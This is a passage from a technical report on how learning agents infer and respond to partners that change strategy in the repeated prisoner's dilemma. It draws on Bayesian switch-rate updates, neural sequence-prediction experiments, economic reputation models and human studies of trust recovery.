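A partner's moves can change even though it follows the same rule throughout. For example, a partner that cooperates in round 1, defects in rounds 2 to 20 and cooperates again in round 21 may be playing tit for tat against an agent that defected in rounds 1 to 19 and cooperated in round 20. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) classifies tit for tat as a stationary strategy because it depends on past moves and not on the round number. All the evidence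 about such a partner stays relevant, and the agent only has to work out the rule. The Bayesian player in *Inferring to C or not to C* (2023) does this for partners defined by their probabilities of cooperating after a cooperative move and after a defection. It starts with a uniform prior over both probabilities and updates it every round.

The partner may instead have switched from one rule to another. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish slow adaptation, in which a partner's policy changes by a limited amount each round, from abrupt changes, which have no such limit. Meulemans and colleagues used naive learners, which adapt slowly, whereas a long-time defector that switches to tit for tat changes abruptly.

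An abrupt change in a partner's strategy can be hard to detect. In one of Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' examples, a partner defects at random 75% of the time, and the agent learns that its best reply is to defect in every round. The partner then switches to tit for tat. If the agent keeps defecting, the partner will defect in every round too, so it will look more hostile than before even though cooperating with it has become worthwhile.

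Finally, a different player may have taken over. Research on ad hoc teamwork, where an agent must work with unfamiliar teammates, mostly leaves this case out. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) notes that many methods assume that the number and type of teammates stay the same within an episode. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) calls teams "closed" if nobody joins or leaves.

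A partner that changes its rule can remember earlier rounds, which a replacement partner has not seen. Suppose an agent has defected for twenty rounds and its partner now switches to grim trigger. If the new rule counts the earlier defections, the partner will defect for good. If it counts only what happens from now on, as a newcomer's rule would, the partner will open with cooperation. A designer who adds changing partners to a training pool has to choose whether the new rule counts earlier rounds. In *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, Koolen and van Erven (2010) consider a similar choice for prediction algorithms. They ask whether a learning predictor that takes over partway through a sequence should learn from all the data or only from the part it is responsible for.

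### A changing partner as one larger type

A partner type can include a change of behaviour, even a random one. Suppose friendly partners cooperate 90% of the time and hostile ones 10%, whatever the agent does. Some partners start hostile and have a 1% chance of turning friendly for good before each round after the first.

The agent cannot see whether such a partner has turned friendly, but it can calculate the probability that the partner will cooperate. In round 2, this probability is 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 90% = 10.8%. In round 3, it is 17.4% if the partner cooperated in round 2 and 10.9% if it defected. The same method gives a probability of cooperation after every possible history. A partner with no hidden moods that cooperated with these probabilities would produce each sequence of moves with the same probability as this one, so no agent could tell the two apart.

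The list is therefore a single type, just like tit for tat. Koolen and van Erven give a related construction for hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and determines what an observer is likely to see. A Bayesian mixture of several such models is one larger hidden Markov model. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* mentions rules over the whole history as one way to handle changing behaviour, but calls identifying, tracking and predicting such changes a significant open problem. Treating a changing partner as a single type is formally easy, but someone still has to decide which changes to include and how likely they are.

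The prior includes the probability that a partner will change its rule during an episode. If every partner in a pool keeps its rule, that probability is zero, whether or not the designer intended it. A pool can also include both partners that keep their rule and partners that change it, and the agent can then learn within an episode which kind it has met.

### The update with a switch rate

Treating every possible history of changes as a separate type would make the list of types enormous. It is easier to keep the simple types and let the belief move between them. Let M(θ′ → θ) be the probability that a partner of type θ′ in one round will be of type θ in the next. Before each round, the agent mixes its belief b by these probabilities:

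b⁻(θ) = Σ_θ′ b(θ′) × M(θ′ → θ)

After seeing the partner's move c, it applies the likelihood as before:

b_new(θ) ∝ b⁻(θ) × θ(c | h)

If partners never change, the first step leaves the belief as it was, and the two steps together are ordinary Bayes' rule.

With two types and a switch rate s in both directions, the mixing step is simple to write in terms of odds. If the odds are x to 1 that the partner is hostile, then before the next move they become

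[ (1 − s)x + s ] ÷ [ sx + (1 − s) ]

If the switch rate s is below one half, the odds on the partner's type in the next round can never exceed (1 − s)/s, however large the current odds x are. With a switch rate of 1%, for example, the ceiling is 99 to 1. At a switch rate of zero there is no ceiling, and evidence can accumulate without limit. At one half, the odds return to even before every move, so earlier moves don't help the agent predict the next one. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the same update, using the logarithm of the odds, for people judging which of two sources is producing a noisy signal.

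People seem to learn from experience how often a source changes. In one of Glaze and colleagues' experiments, the probability that the source changed on a given trial ranged from 5% to 95% across blocks of trials, and participants weren't told the rate. The rates that best explained their choices had a correlation of 0.72 with the true rates.

The matrix M can also describe a partner that may be replaced by a random newcomer from the pool. This case fits the "fixed share" algorithm that Koolen and van Erven build on, where the type stays the same with probability 1 − α and is redrawn from the prior with probability α. The newcomer can have the same type as its predecessor, so with two equally common types, α = 2% corresponds to a switch rate of 1%.

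Mixing also restores a positive probability to types that the evidence has ruled out. In the earlier pool of always defect and tit for tat, a cooperative move after twenty defections had no explanation. If defectors can switch to tit for tat, then tit for tat has a positive probability before every move. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) describes another approach, in which a separate neural network tracks how well each type explains the teammate's behaviour over time and signals a change. The survey recommends this approach for teammates that switch to a type with a low or zero probability.

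Neither approach helps if the new type is missing from the list. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) tested a Bayesian method that quickly recognised which of several stationary strategies its opponent was using. The method failed when the opponent switched to a strategy that reasoned about the other player, because the method had no model of such an opponent.

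### Recovering from twenty defections

If friendly and hostile partners are equally common at the start and the agent has seen twenty defections in a row, how many cooperative moves in a row would bring the odds back to even?

Each move is nine times as likely to come from one type as from the other, so it multiplies or divides the odds that the partner is hostile by 9. If partners never switch type, twenty defections make those odds 9²⁰ to 1, and it takes twenty cooperative moves to bring the odds back to even. The table shows how this changes if partners can switch in either direction.

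| Switch rate per round | 100-round episodes with at least one switch | Probability that the partner is friendly after 20 defections | Cooperative moves needed for even odds or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 in 10¹⁹ | 20 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1 in 80,000 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1 in 8,000 | 4 |
| 1% | 63% | 1 in 790 | 2 |
| 10% | nearly all | 1 in 73 | 1 |

At a switch rate of 1%, the probability that the partner is friendly rises to 9% after one cooperative move, 50% after two and 90% after three. At a switch rate of 0.01%, it reaches only 45% after four cooperative moves and 88% after five.

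The number of moves needed is roughly log[(1 − s)/s] ÷ log 9, where s is the switch rate. The numerator is the highest certainty the agent can reach, in log odds, and the denominator is the evidence from each move. The number of moves therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/s, so making switches a hundred times rarer adds only about two moves.

The number of past defections hardly matters once the agent's belief is near its ceiling. With a 1% switch rate, the agent needs two cooperative moves to recover, whether they follow five, twenty or a thousand defections. Without switching, it would need one for each defection. Even a switch rate of 0.01%, at which only one episode in a hundred contains a switch, cuts recovery time to a quarter of what it is when switches are impossible.

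Recovery takes longer when the types are harder to tell apart. Suppose friendly partners cooperate 60% of the time and hostile ones 40%, and the agent assumes a 1% chance that its partner switches type on each move. After twenty defections, the agent needs to see eight cooperative moves in a row before it considers the partner more likely friendly than hostile.

A high switch rate can also cause errors. At 10%, a single cooperative move is enough for the agent to infer that its partner is probably friendly, but a hostile partner makes such a move once every ten rounds. Glaze and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between noticing changes quickly and identifying a steady source, which is most severe when each piece of evidence is weak. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) notes that methods for tracking an opponent's changes usually assume that the opponent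 keeps each policy for several episodes, since one that switched very often would look random.

All these figures describe the agent's beliefs. Whether it should cooperate again also depends on the payoffs and the number of rounds left.

### Networks trained on hidden changes

An agent that adapts from memory has no explicit switch rate, so it would have to learn one from its training data. Genewein and colleagues tested whether networks can do this in a prediction task where they could calculate the best possible answer.

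Their data were sequences of 256 zeros and ones, divided into segments. In each segment, the symbols came from a coin with a fixed bias, and the next segment used a new coin. The researchers drew the biases from a Beta(½, ½) distribution and never told the networks where a segment ended. A partner that ignores the agent but occasionally changes how often it cooperates would pose the same kind of problem. Genewein and colleagues placed the changes in four ways:

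| Name | Where the changes fall |
|---|---|
| Regular periodic | Every segment has the same length |
| Random uniform | Each segment's length is a random number, with all lengths up to a maximum equally likely |
| PTW | The sequence changes at its midpoint with probability ½; if it does, each half changes at its own midpoint with probability ½, and so on |
| LIN | After n symbols of a segment, a change comes with probability 1/(2n) |

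PTW (Partition Tree Weighting) and LIN are also the names of exact Bayesian predictors for the last two kinds of sequence. Each averages predictions over many possible ways of dividing the sequence into segments, giving more weight to divisions that better fit the symbols so far. Within a segment, both predict a one with probability (number of ones so far + ½)/(n + 1), where n is the number of symbols seen so far. Another benchmark was an "oracle" that was given the time of each change and restarted its counts there.

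The researchers trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with an extra memory stack, and transformers, each from ten random starting points. They trained the networks to minimise log loss, and the Bayesian mixture achieves the lowest log loss, as shown earlier. They then measured how much each network's total log loss on 10,000 new sequences exceeded that of a predictor that knew every change and every coin's bias.

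When tested on the kind of data they were trained on, the networks came very close to the exact predictors. With LIN sequences, every network matched LIN almost exactly from every starting point. With PTW sequences, results varied more between starting points, and the best run of each design was nearly optimal, with a slightly larger error for the plain recurrent network. With regular changes, the networks learned when the next change was due and did about as well as the oracle. No exact Bayesian predictor was available for random uniform lengths, but networks trained on these sequences did better than LIN.

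This is good evidence that training can instil a detailed prior over changes. The PTW and LIN rules differ only in where changes occur, and a network has to learn the difference from the symbols alone. Under LIN, a segment also becomes less likely to end the longer it lasts. The probability that it ends at the next opportunity is 2.5% after 20 symbols and 0.05% after 1,000. If partners changed this way, recovery would take longer after a longer bad history, but only in proportion to the logarithm of its length.

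### When the changes come at unexpected times

The networks kept predicting as if changes followed the training pattern, even when the test data did not. When Genewein and colleagues tested LIN-trained networks on random uniform segments, their losses closely followed those of the exact LIN predictor. Because these networks had learned LIN's prior so well, they did worse than networks trained on random uniform segments. Networks trained on PTW sequences were slightly more robust than the exact PTW predictor, but those that had fitted PTW better in training seemed less robust.

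The same assumptions help explain why the networks got worse on longer sequences, although LSTMs, with or without a stack, did best on them. PTW puts its most likely change at the midpoint, which is symbol 128 in training but symbol 256 in a sequence twice as long. In one example, an LSTM trained on 256 symbols read a sequence of 512 that contained no change. Its loss exceeded PTW's by the most around symbol 128, where changes had been most common in training, and around symbol 384, a multiple of 128.

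For an agent with partners, the timing of changes in the pool would then matter as well as their number. If partners in the pool reform only in round 20, the agent may learn to expect reform then and to discount it in round 60.

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, found that transformers also learn from training when changes tend to happen. Their transformers predicted a number from a set of inputs, using sequences of 30 examples. The linear rule linking inputs to numbers changed once per sequence, always between positions 10 and 20 in training. The predictions of a transformer given only this range closely matched an exact Bayesian average over the possible change points. A transformer given no information about timing recovered about as quickly after the change, and Dudley and colleagues' explanation is that it had learned the range from the training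 data. Before the change, both were less accurate than a transformer given the exact position, because they had to allow for the possibility that the rule had already changed.

In another version, the new rule was nearly the opposite of the old one. When the time of the change was predictable, a transformer learned to use the old examples as evidence for the opposite rule rather than discard them. The equivalent for partners is a pool in which a partner's old type predicts its new one. An agent trained on such a pool could learn the probability of each transition between types as well as the overall switch rate.

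### Networks trained without changes

A network trained only on sequences without changes should behave as if the switch rate were zero. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested this with transformers trained on sequences whose statistics never changed. Each symbol encoded a pair of values, and each value was drawn at random from a fixed table of probabilities that depended on its own previous value. In the test, the researchers replaced one or both tables after 256 symbols, with no signal in the input to mark the change.

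The transformers' losses closely followed those of an exact Bayesian predictor that assumed no change, through the jump at the switch and the slow decline afterwards. When both tables changed, the transformer was still losing an extra 0.350 bits per symbol at position 1,024 (768 symbols after the change), compared with a calculated 0.345 for the Bayesian predictor. Like the agent that needs twenty cooperative moves to cancel twenty defections, the network was still averaging new evidence with old evidence that no longer applied.

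This result bears directly on the claim that training sets the switch rate. The test sequences were outside the training distribution, so the log-loss proof did not require the network to treat them as a no-change Bayesian would, but it did. However, every symbol after the change was still possible under the old tables, so Bayes' rule always defined an update. It does not define one when a partner breaks a rule that has no exceptions.

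### From prediction to play

These experiments are all prediction tasks, without partners or rewards, and the network's predictions don't affect which symbols come next. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's moves partly determine what it observes. If a defector starts copying the agent's last move, as in the earlier example, the agent may have to risk a point to find out that its partner has changed. A network could learn the right switch rate without learning to take that risk.

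The networks that did train on changes saw them often. PTW sequences contained four changes on average, and Dudley and colleagues put one in every sequence. With a switch rate of 0.01%, 99 out of 100 episodes of the prisoner's dilemma would contain no change. An exact Bayesian would still recover from twenty defections within five cooperative moves, but a network trained at that rate would have had far less practice with changes. None of the three experiments tested whether networks learn such a low switch rate accurately.

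## When an agent cooperates again with a reformed partner

An agent that suspects its partner has changed can still be right to keep defecting, because cooperating with an unchanged defector loses a point. The payoffs and the number of rounds left determine how strong the suspicion must be before the agent should cooperate. The agent's evidence of a change depends on the partner, which may start cooperating openly or may wait for the agent to cooperate first.

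### A partner that shows its change

Suppose a partner always defects, except that it makes the wrong move in 1% of rounds. In each round it also has a small chance of reforming, which means switching to tit for tat, beginning with a cooperative move. The agent has defected throughout, and the partner now cooperates for the first time, either by mistake or because it has reformed. If partners reform at a rate of 0.1% per round, the probability of reform is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 9%. At a rate of 0.01% per round, it is about 1%.

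The agent defected in that same round, so a reformed partner will defect in the next one. To restart cooperation, the agent has to cooperate while its partner defects, which loses 1 point. Whether this is the right decision after a single cooperative move still depends on the prior. By the calculation in the next subsection, a 9% chance of reform justifies it if at least a dozen or so rounds are left, but a 1% chance never does in a 100-round game.

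If the agent keeps defecting, a partner that has switched to tit for tat goes back to defecting too, and the agent gets no second sign of reform. A more patient partner might cooperate for several rounds whatever the agent does, and only then start copying the agent's moves. Such a partner can convince almost any agent whose prior allows for reform, because each further cooperative move multiplies the odds of reform by 100. Even if only 0.01% of defectors reform this way per round, the probability of reform rises to about 50% after two cooperative moves and 99% after three.

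However, a partner that cooperates with a defecting agent may also have become an unconditional cooperator, and the best reply to that type is to keep defecting. Evidence that a partner has changed is therefore a reason to cooperate only if the prior makes it likely enough that the partner's cooperation will start to depend on whether the agent cooperates.

### A partner that waits for the agent

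Now suppose that a reformed partner copies the agent's previous move from the start. The agent has been defecting, so the partner defects as well, just as it did before it reformed. Fifty more rounds of mutual defection give the agent no evidence about whether the partner has reformed, because both types would make the same moves. The probability of reform still rises, but only because the prior includes a chance of reform in every round, and these observations cannot correct that rate if it is wrong.

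To find out whether the partner has reformed, the agent has to cooperate once and see how the partner replies in the next round. The agent should defect in that next round, since the partner probably hasn't reformed. If the partner cooperates in that round, the agent cooperates from then on. The table shows what this trial earns when R rounds are left, counting the current one.

| Round of the trial | Agent's payoff if the partner has reformed | Agent's payoff if it still always defects |
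|---|---|---|
| 1: agent cooperates | −1 | −1 |
| 2: agent defects and sees the reply | 2 | 0 |
| 3: agent cooperates only if the partner did | −1 | 0 |
| 4 to R − 1: both cooperate, or both defect | 1 per round | 0 |
| R: agent defects | 2 | 0 |
| Total | R − 2 | −1 |

The agent pays for its defection in round 2 by losing a point in round 3, when the partner copies it. Let q be the probability that the partner is playing tit for tat when it replies. An agent that never tries gets 0, so the trial's average gain is

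q(R − 2) − (1 − q) = q(R − 1) − 1

and the trial beats never trying if q is above 1/(R − 1). (The formula holds for three or more rounds.) With 50 rounds left, the threshold is about 2%, and with 10 left it is 11%. The agent could instead cooperate in round 2 without waiting for the reply. This gains q(R + 1) − 2 on average, which is better only if q is above one half.

### When the trial pays

In this example, the agent plays a 100-round game against a partner that starts as an unconditional defector and has a 0.1% chance of switching to tit for tat before each round after the first. For now, a reformed partner never relapses, neither player makes mistakes and the agent gets only one trial. If the agent cooperates in round t, the partner has had t chances to reform by the time it replies, so q is 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Counting round t, 101 − t rounds are left.

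In round 11, q is 1.09%, just below the threshold of 1.12%, so a trial would lose points on average. In round 12, q is 1.19% and the threshold is 1.14%, so a trial would gain points on average. But the agent would do better to wait, because a later trial is more likely to find a reformed partner, though it leaves fewer rounds in which to benefit. The best round for the trial is round 49, when it gains 1.44 points on average.

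| Chance of reform per round | Defectors that reform within 100 rounds | First round in which a trial pays | Best round for a single trial | Average gain in that round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 2% | never | none | none |
| 0.05% | 5% | 28 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 12 | 49 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 63% | 2 | 44 | 19.0 |

In a 100-round game, a trial is never worthwhile if the partner's chance of reforming is below about 0.04% per round. For a game of T rounds, this limit is roughly 4/T², because the trial's gain depends on how long the partner has had to reform multiplied by how long the agent has left to benefit. In a 1,000-round game, the limit is about 0.0004% per round.

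At a rate of 0.1%, the assumption of a single trial makes no difference. An agent that could try as often as it liked would still try only once, because a second trial is worthwhile only when the rate is above about 0.12%. At 1%, several trials would do better than one.

Relapse matters more. Suppose defectors reform at 0.1% per round but reformed partners relapse at 10% per round. At most about 1% of partners would be reformed at any time, and cooperation with a reformed partner would last only about ten rounds. By trying to cooperate again, an agent would then gain about 0.1 points on average and lose 1 point.

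The result of a trial also depends on the type the partner changes into. A partner that switches to grim trigger and counts the agent's earlier defections will never cooperate, so no trial can succeed. A partner that waits for two cooperative moves in a row before cooperating will look unreformed if the agent tries only one.

By this calculation, a Bayes-optimal agent trained with defectors that reform at a rate of 0.02% per round should never try to restart cooperation in a 100-round game, while one trained with a rate of 0.1% should try once, about halfway through. This assumes that the agent tracks the round number. But Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds enough for their small networks to behave roughly as they would in a game without an end. Such networks may therefore respond to the reform rate without timing the attempt well.

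### How trust returns in economic models

Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s, mostly with borrowers, firms and governments as the partners. In many of their models, a partner's hidden type can change, and others must decide when to trust it again. These models differ mainly in what others can still observe about the partner after they stop trusting it.

Levine (2021), in *The Reputation Trap*, analyses a case close to the one above. A long-lived player, such as a firm, chooses in each period whether to make an effort, at a cost c between 0 and 1. A customer chooses at the same time whether to buy. Good firms always make the effort and bad firms never do. Normal firms earn 1 from a sale, minus the cost of any effort, and choose what is best for them. Firms occasionally change type without customers noticing. If a customer buys, the next customer learns for certain whether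 the firm made an effort. If nobody buys, the next customer learns this only with probability π.

A normal firm that expects a sale knows that its effort will be seen. One that expects no sale knows that its effort will probably go unnoticed. Let δ be the probability that the firm survives to the next period, and p the probability that customers find out about its effort. Effort then pays if

δp(1 − c) > (1 − δ)c

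The condition becomes c < δ for a firm with a good reputation, where p is 1, and c < δπ/(1 − δ + δπ) for a firm with a bad reputation, where p is π. If δ is 0.9 and π is 0.1, the two limits are 0.90 and 0.47. At any cost between them, a normal firm with a good reputation works to keep it, but an identical firm with a bad reputation doesn't try to improve it. Levine calls this a reputation trap. The trap narrows as more information gets out without sales. If π is 0.5, it exists only for costs between 0.82 and 0.90.

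A normal firm in the trap resembles a tit for tat partner facing an agent that defects. The firm would behave well if customers trusted it, but because they don't, it behaves like a bad firm. It escapes when its type happens to change to good, because a good firm makes the effort even without sales, and customers eventually notice.

The agent in the prisoner's dilemma has more to gain from a test than these customers do. Each customer lives for one period, so one who buys to test the firm takes the whole risk, while later customers benefit from knowing the result. If a purchase is worth V to the customer when the firm makes an effort and −1 when it doesn't, the customer buys only if the probability of effort is above 1/(1 + V), which is one half when V is 1. An agent with 50 rounds left will collect the later benefits itself, so it needs a probability of only about 2%.

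Levine also assumes that customers can't coordinate a return to buying. If nobody buys for long enough, the firm has probably become normal again, so customers could in principle all resume on an agreed date. Levine considers this implausible because they would have to agree on when events in the distant past happened, so customers in the model don't condition on the date. A trained agent can use elapsed time without any such agreement, because a partner playing tit for tat will reciprocate a cooperative move in any round.

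The trap also depends on the order of moves. Levine shows that it cannot arise if the firm decides whether to make an effort after seeing that a customer has bought. A normal firm would respond to the sale with effort, so the customer should buy whenever the firm is probably normal.

Trust returns without such a leap if the partner's behaviour stays visible. In *Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006), households decide whether to produce goods, and the government then either taxes them at a normal rate or confiscates everything. A trustworthy government always taxes normally, while an opportunistic one can do either. When types can't change, one confiscation proves that the government is opportunistic, and households never produce again. If there is any chance that the government will be replaced by one of the other type, trust can recover. After a confiscation, the probability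 that the government is trustworthy drops to the chance that a trustworthy one has just taken over. It then rises with every period without a confiscation.

This recovery is gradual because an opportunistic government sometimes behaves well too. In Phelan's equilibrium, it confiscates just often enough to leave households indifferent about producing. If μ is the probability that the government is trustworthy, a is the chance that an opportunistic government gives way to a trustworthy one, and b is the chance of the reverse, then after a period without confiscation the new probability is

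μ′ = (1 − a − b) × μ/μ* + a

where μ* is the level at which households would produce even if every opportunistic government confiscated. With a and b both 1% and μ* at 80%, full trust returns after 14 periods without confiscation. If a is only 0.1%, it takes 24. As with visible reform in the prisoner's dilemma, making change ten times rarer delays recovery by a limited number of observations. The model gets this result partly because Phelan assumes that the government sets an observable tax rate even when almost nobody produces.

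Lenders can also resume lending simply because time has passed. *Resumption of Lending in a Reputational Model of Sovereign Debt* (Cole, Dow and English, 1989) models governments as either stable or unstable. Unstable governments care less about future credit because they expect to lose power sooner. When one defaults, lenders conclude that it is unstable and stop lending. Their estimate of the probability that the country has a stable government then rises towards its long-run average, since the government may have been replaced, and they lend again once that probability is high enough.

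The same retrial calculation applies to lenders after a government defaults, but without tit for tat. Suppose stable and unstable governments each have a 5% chance per year of giving way to the other kind, and lenders want at least a 30% chance that the government is stable. They will resume lending nine years after a default. If they want a 60% chance, waiting alone will never be enough, because the probability they assign to a stable government can't rise above its long-run average of 50%.

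Cole and colleagues doubt that lenders usually just wait. A stable government that inherits a bad record can signal its stability by offering to repay part of the old debt, which an unstable government would be less willing to do. They show that such offers can undermine the equilibrium in which lenders wait for a fixed period, and they find partial repayment in almost every historical case they examine. A later version of the paper, *Default, Settlement, and Signalling* (1994), adds that the time countries spent excluded from the loan market varied a lot, but they usually returned soon after a settlement, which fits signalling better than a fixed waiting time.

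The possibility of change can give good partners a reason to send signals. In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, Mailath and Samuelson (2001) describe competent and inept firms that occasionally leave the market, and newcomers that compete to inherit their reputations. Competent firms work hard to distinguish themselves from inept ones. According to Phelan, they could not do this in the corresponding equilibrium if types were permanent.

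In these models, people who stop trusting a partner know that types can change and how often. An agent trained on a pool of partners can learn this only if some partners in the pool change type. The agent also needs a different prior for reformed partners that show their change than for those that keep defecting until the agent approaches them. If the pool includes only the first kind, the agent has no reason to approach a partner that is still defecting.

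### How people revise bad impressions

People seem to treat bad impressions of others as more provisional than good ones. In *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018), participants repeatedly predicted whether each of two people, or "agents", would give a stranger painful electric shocks in exchange for money. They learned after each prediction whether they were correct, and regularly rated both agents' character. The researchers generated the agents' choices from a formula. The "bad" agent would give a shock for about £0.43, while the "good" one required about £2.40.

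Siegel and colleagues matched the two sequences so that an ideal Bayesian observer would learn equally well about both agents, but participants changed their beliefs about the bad agent more readily and reported being less certain about it. In the first study, with 38 participants, the gap in estimated volatility was 0.43 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.015 for the ideal observer. The effect is moderate, since a difference of 0.5 on this scale corresponds to about a 20% difference in the variance of beliefs. The effect replicated with 163 participants, and with 135 participants when the agents' choices were noisier.

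When Siegel and colleagues asked a separate group to predict how most people would choose, the average answer was about halfway between the two agents. This suggests that the asymmetry doesn't arise because people expect others to behave well and are surprised when they don't. The asymmetry also disappeared when participants judged basketball players of high and low skill, so it doesn't apply to every kind of poor performance.

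In this report's terms, people behave as if bad partners had a higher switch rate than good ones. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* interprets the results similarly, as consistent with Bayesian learning by people who perceive bad agents as more volatile. This perception would make it easier to resume cooperation with someone who improves.

The size of the asymmetry varies between people. *Exposure to violence affects the development of moral impressions and trust behavior* found the asymmetry among men in prison, but it was smaller in those who had been exposed to more violence. *A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* reports a much smaller asymmetry in 20 people with the disorder than in 106 people without it. The prison result would fit the idea that people learn from experience how likely bad partners are to improve,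 but the correlation could have many other causes.

These experiments are more relevant to visible reform than to hidden reform. The agents never changed their preferences, and participants saw every choice whether or not they trusted the agent, so they could keep learning without risking anything. When Siegel and colleagues let participants entrust money to the agents after the task, participants gave the bad agent less than half as much as the good one. Even a belief that is easy to revise can lead people to avoid a partner, and they may then never see the evidence that would change it.

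Generous strategies avoid this problem by sometimes cooperating after a defection. Siegel and colleagues cite evolutionary models in which such strategies outcompete ones that end cooperation after a single betrayal, and experiments in which people use them in noisy repeated prisoner's dilemmas. An agent that cooperates in a random 10% of rounds would test a silently reformed partner within about ten rounds on average, without calculating any probabilities. Against an unchanged defector, it would lose about 10 points in a 100-round game. If reform is rare, that is a large loss compared with the 1 point lost in a single trial.

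### Artificial agents whose partners switch

Researchers have built agents that cope with changing partners, but mostly in tasks where the change is visible. *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents* (Ravula, Alkoby and Stone, 2019) uses a game in which two predators on a grid have to catch the same stationary prey. The teammate's type is the prey it is heading for, which can change during the game. If the agent misses the change, the two may head for different prey and fail.

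A Bayesian update that assumes a fixed type recovers slowly when a teammate changes type. To avoid this, Ravula and colleagues developed the neural network mentioned earlier, which detects when a different type starts to fit the teammate's moves better. The agent then discards the evidence from before the switch. The network outperformed existing Bayesian methods for finding change points.

The detector's training data also reflect an assumption about how common switches are. Ravula and colleagues trained it on simulated stretches of play, balancing those with a switch against those without one. If switches are much rarer in use than in training, a network trained this way will tend to report too many. A false alarm makes the agent restart its inference in the predator game, and in the prisoner's dilemma it could make the agent cooperate with a defector that hasn't changed.

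*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026) studies this problem in robots that share a workspace with another agent. The other agent can change its type once per episode, at an unknown time, and the robot must detect the change quickly enough to stay safe. The robot updates its belief with a learned rule whose step size becomes nearly constant during training. The robot's sensitivity to a change therefore depends on other weights that training has fixed, much as a meta-trained agent's implied switch rate would.

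In both tasks, the agent can see the change in its partner's movements, whatever the agent itself does. Neither task contains the trap of mutual defection, in which the agent's own behaviour hides its partner's reform. The predators also share a goal, so the agent has no reason to exploit its teammate.

These two studies and the earlier ones by Weis, Zintgraf, Meulemans and their colleagues do not directly test the third claim of the Bayesian account, that the probability of reform in the training pool determines whether cooperation resumes. A direct test would vary how often defectors reform in training and then measure whether the trained agent cooperates with a reformed partner.

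Researchers could easily test this by training agents on partner pools that differ only in the reform rate, with rates above and below 0.04% for a 100-round game, and then pairing the agents with partners that reform openly or silently.

### A learned prior or poor training?

An agent that never cooperates again after a partner defects may have learned that reform is too rare to be worth testing for, or it may have trained with many reformed partners and failed to learn how to respond to them. The two agents can behave the same way, but a designer would need to change the pool of training partners for the first and improve the training for the second.

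Poor training is a serious possibility because a trial of cooperation, like the offers discussed earlier, lowers the agent's score until it has learned what to do next. At a reform rate of 0.1%, an agent loses 0.9 points on average if it cooperates in round 49, sees its partner cooperate in round 50 and then defects for the rest of the game. It gains 1.44 points only if it instead gives up a point in round 51 and cooperates from then on.

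A lack of data is a smaller problem at this rate. The results of a complete trial vary a lot, since about 5% of trials gain 50 points and the others lose 1. But roughly 230 episodes would be enough for the average gain to reach twice its standard error. At 0.05%, it would take more than 4,000. A network could easily miss so small an advantage, although missing it would lose only 0.2 points per episode. At 1%, an agent that never tries gives up at least 19 points per episode against such partners. If it trained on them often, its prior can't excuse that. (If they made up only a small part of the pool, the average return could still hide the loss, as with the rare types discussed earlier.)

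Existing experiments support each explanation in a different setting. Feder and Urbanke's transformers behaved as if changes were impossible because they had never trained on any, but in their task the network received the same evidence whatever it predicted. Poor training better explains the weak results of the ordinary recurrent agents in Kuo and colleagues' eleven-lever bandit, where agents had to give up reward to gain information, and in Zintgraf and colleagues' Treasure Hunt game. In both cases, agents that also trained to make predictions did better on the same problems, so the training pool can't explain the difference.

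When an agent ignores open and sustained cooperation from a kind of partner that was never in its training pool, the prior is therefore a more likely explanation than poor training. When an agent never tests a silent partner, poor training is at least as likely an explanation as the prior, unless partners in the pool reformed too rarely for testing to be worthwhile.

One experiment could help show whether an agent that keeps defecting against a reformed partner never learned to respond to reform or only fails to take the first cooperative step. A researcher could override the agent's choice once, making it cooperate with a partner whose reform it has not yet observed, and then let it choose freely. If the agent returns to cooperation after the partner cooperates in reply, it has learned how to respond to reform and lacks only the first step. If it keeps defecting even though its training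 pool contained many such partners, it never learned the response. The result would be harder to interpret for an agent whose training pool contained no reformed partners, because Bayes' rule does not define a posterior after a reply that the prior rules out.

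## When the partner is also inferring

The Bayesian account assumes that an agent's partners come from a fixed distribution. A partner that is itself a meta-trained agent can still count as a type, because its frozen weights are a complete rule for choosing its moves. But that rule depends on the partners it trained with. If two agents train together, each one's prior depends on how the other behaves, and therefore on the other's prior.

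### Whose prior comes first?

Suppose agents A and B are about to play 100 rounds, and each will either always defect or play tit for tat. By the earlier calculation, A should cooperate in the first round if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to play tit for tat, and the same goes for B. A's prior about B should therefore depend on B's prior about A, which should depend on what B thinks A's prior is, and so on indefinitely.

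A designer can stop this regress by training the agents in sequence. If A trains on hand-coded partners and B then trains on a pool that contains A, both priors are well defined. But A's prior contains no agent like B, so A may misjudge B when they meet. Training the two together adds agents like B to A's prior, but then each agent's pool changes whenever the other learns.

### The grain of truth

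*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which players can learn about each other without resolving the regress. The players meet for infinitely many rounds and discount later payoffs. Each knows its own payoffs, updates a prior over the other's strategies by Bayes' rule, and plays a best reply to its beliefs. If each prior gives positive probability to the strategy the other player actually uses, a condition called a grain of truth, then both players eventually predict the rest of the game accurately, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

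The earlier bound on log loss helps explain why the predictions become accurate. A player whose prior contains a grain of truth would exceed that bound if it kept making equally bad predictions.

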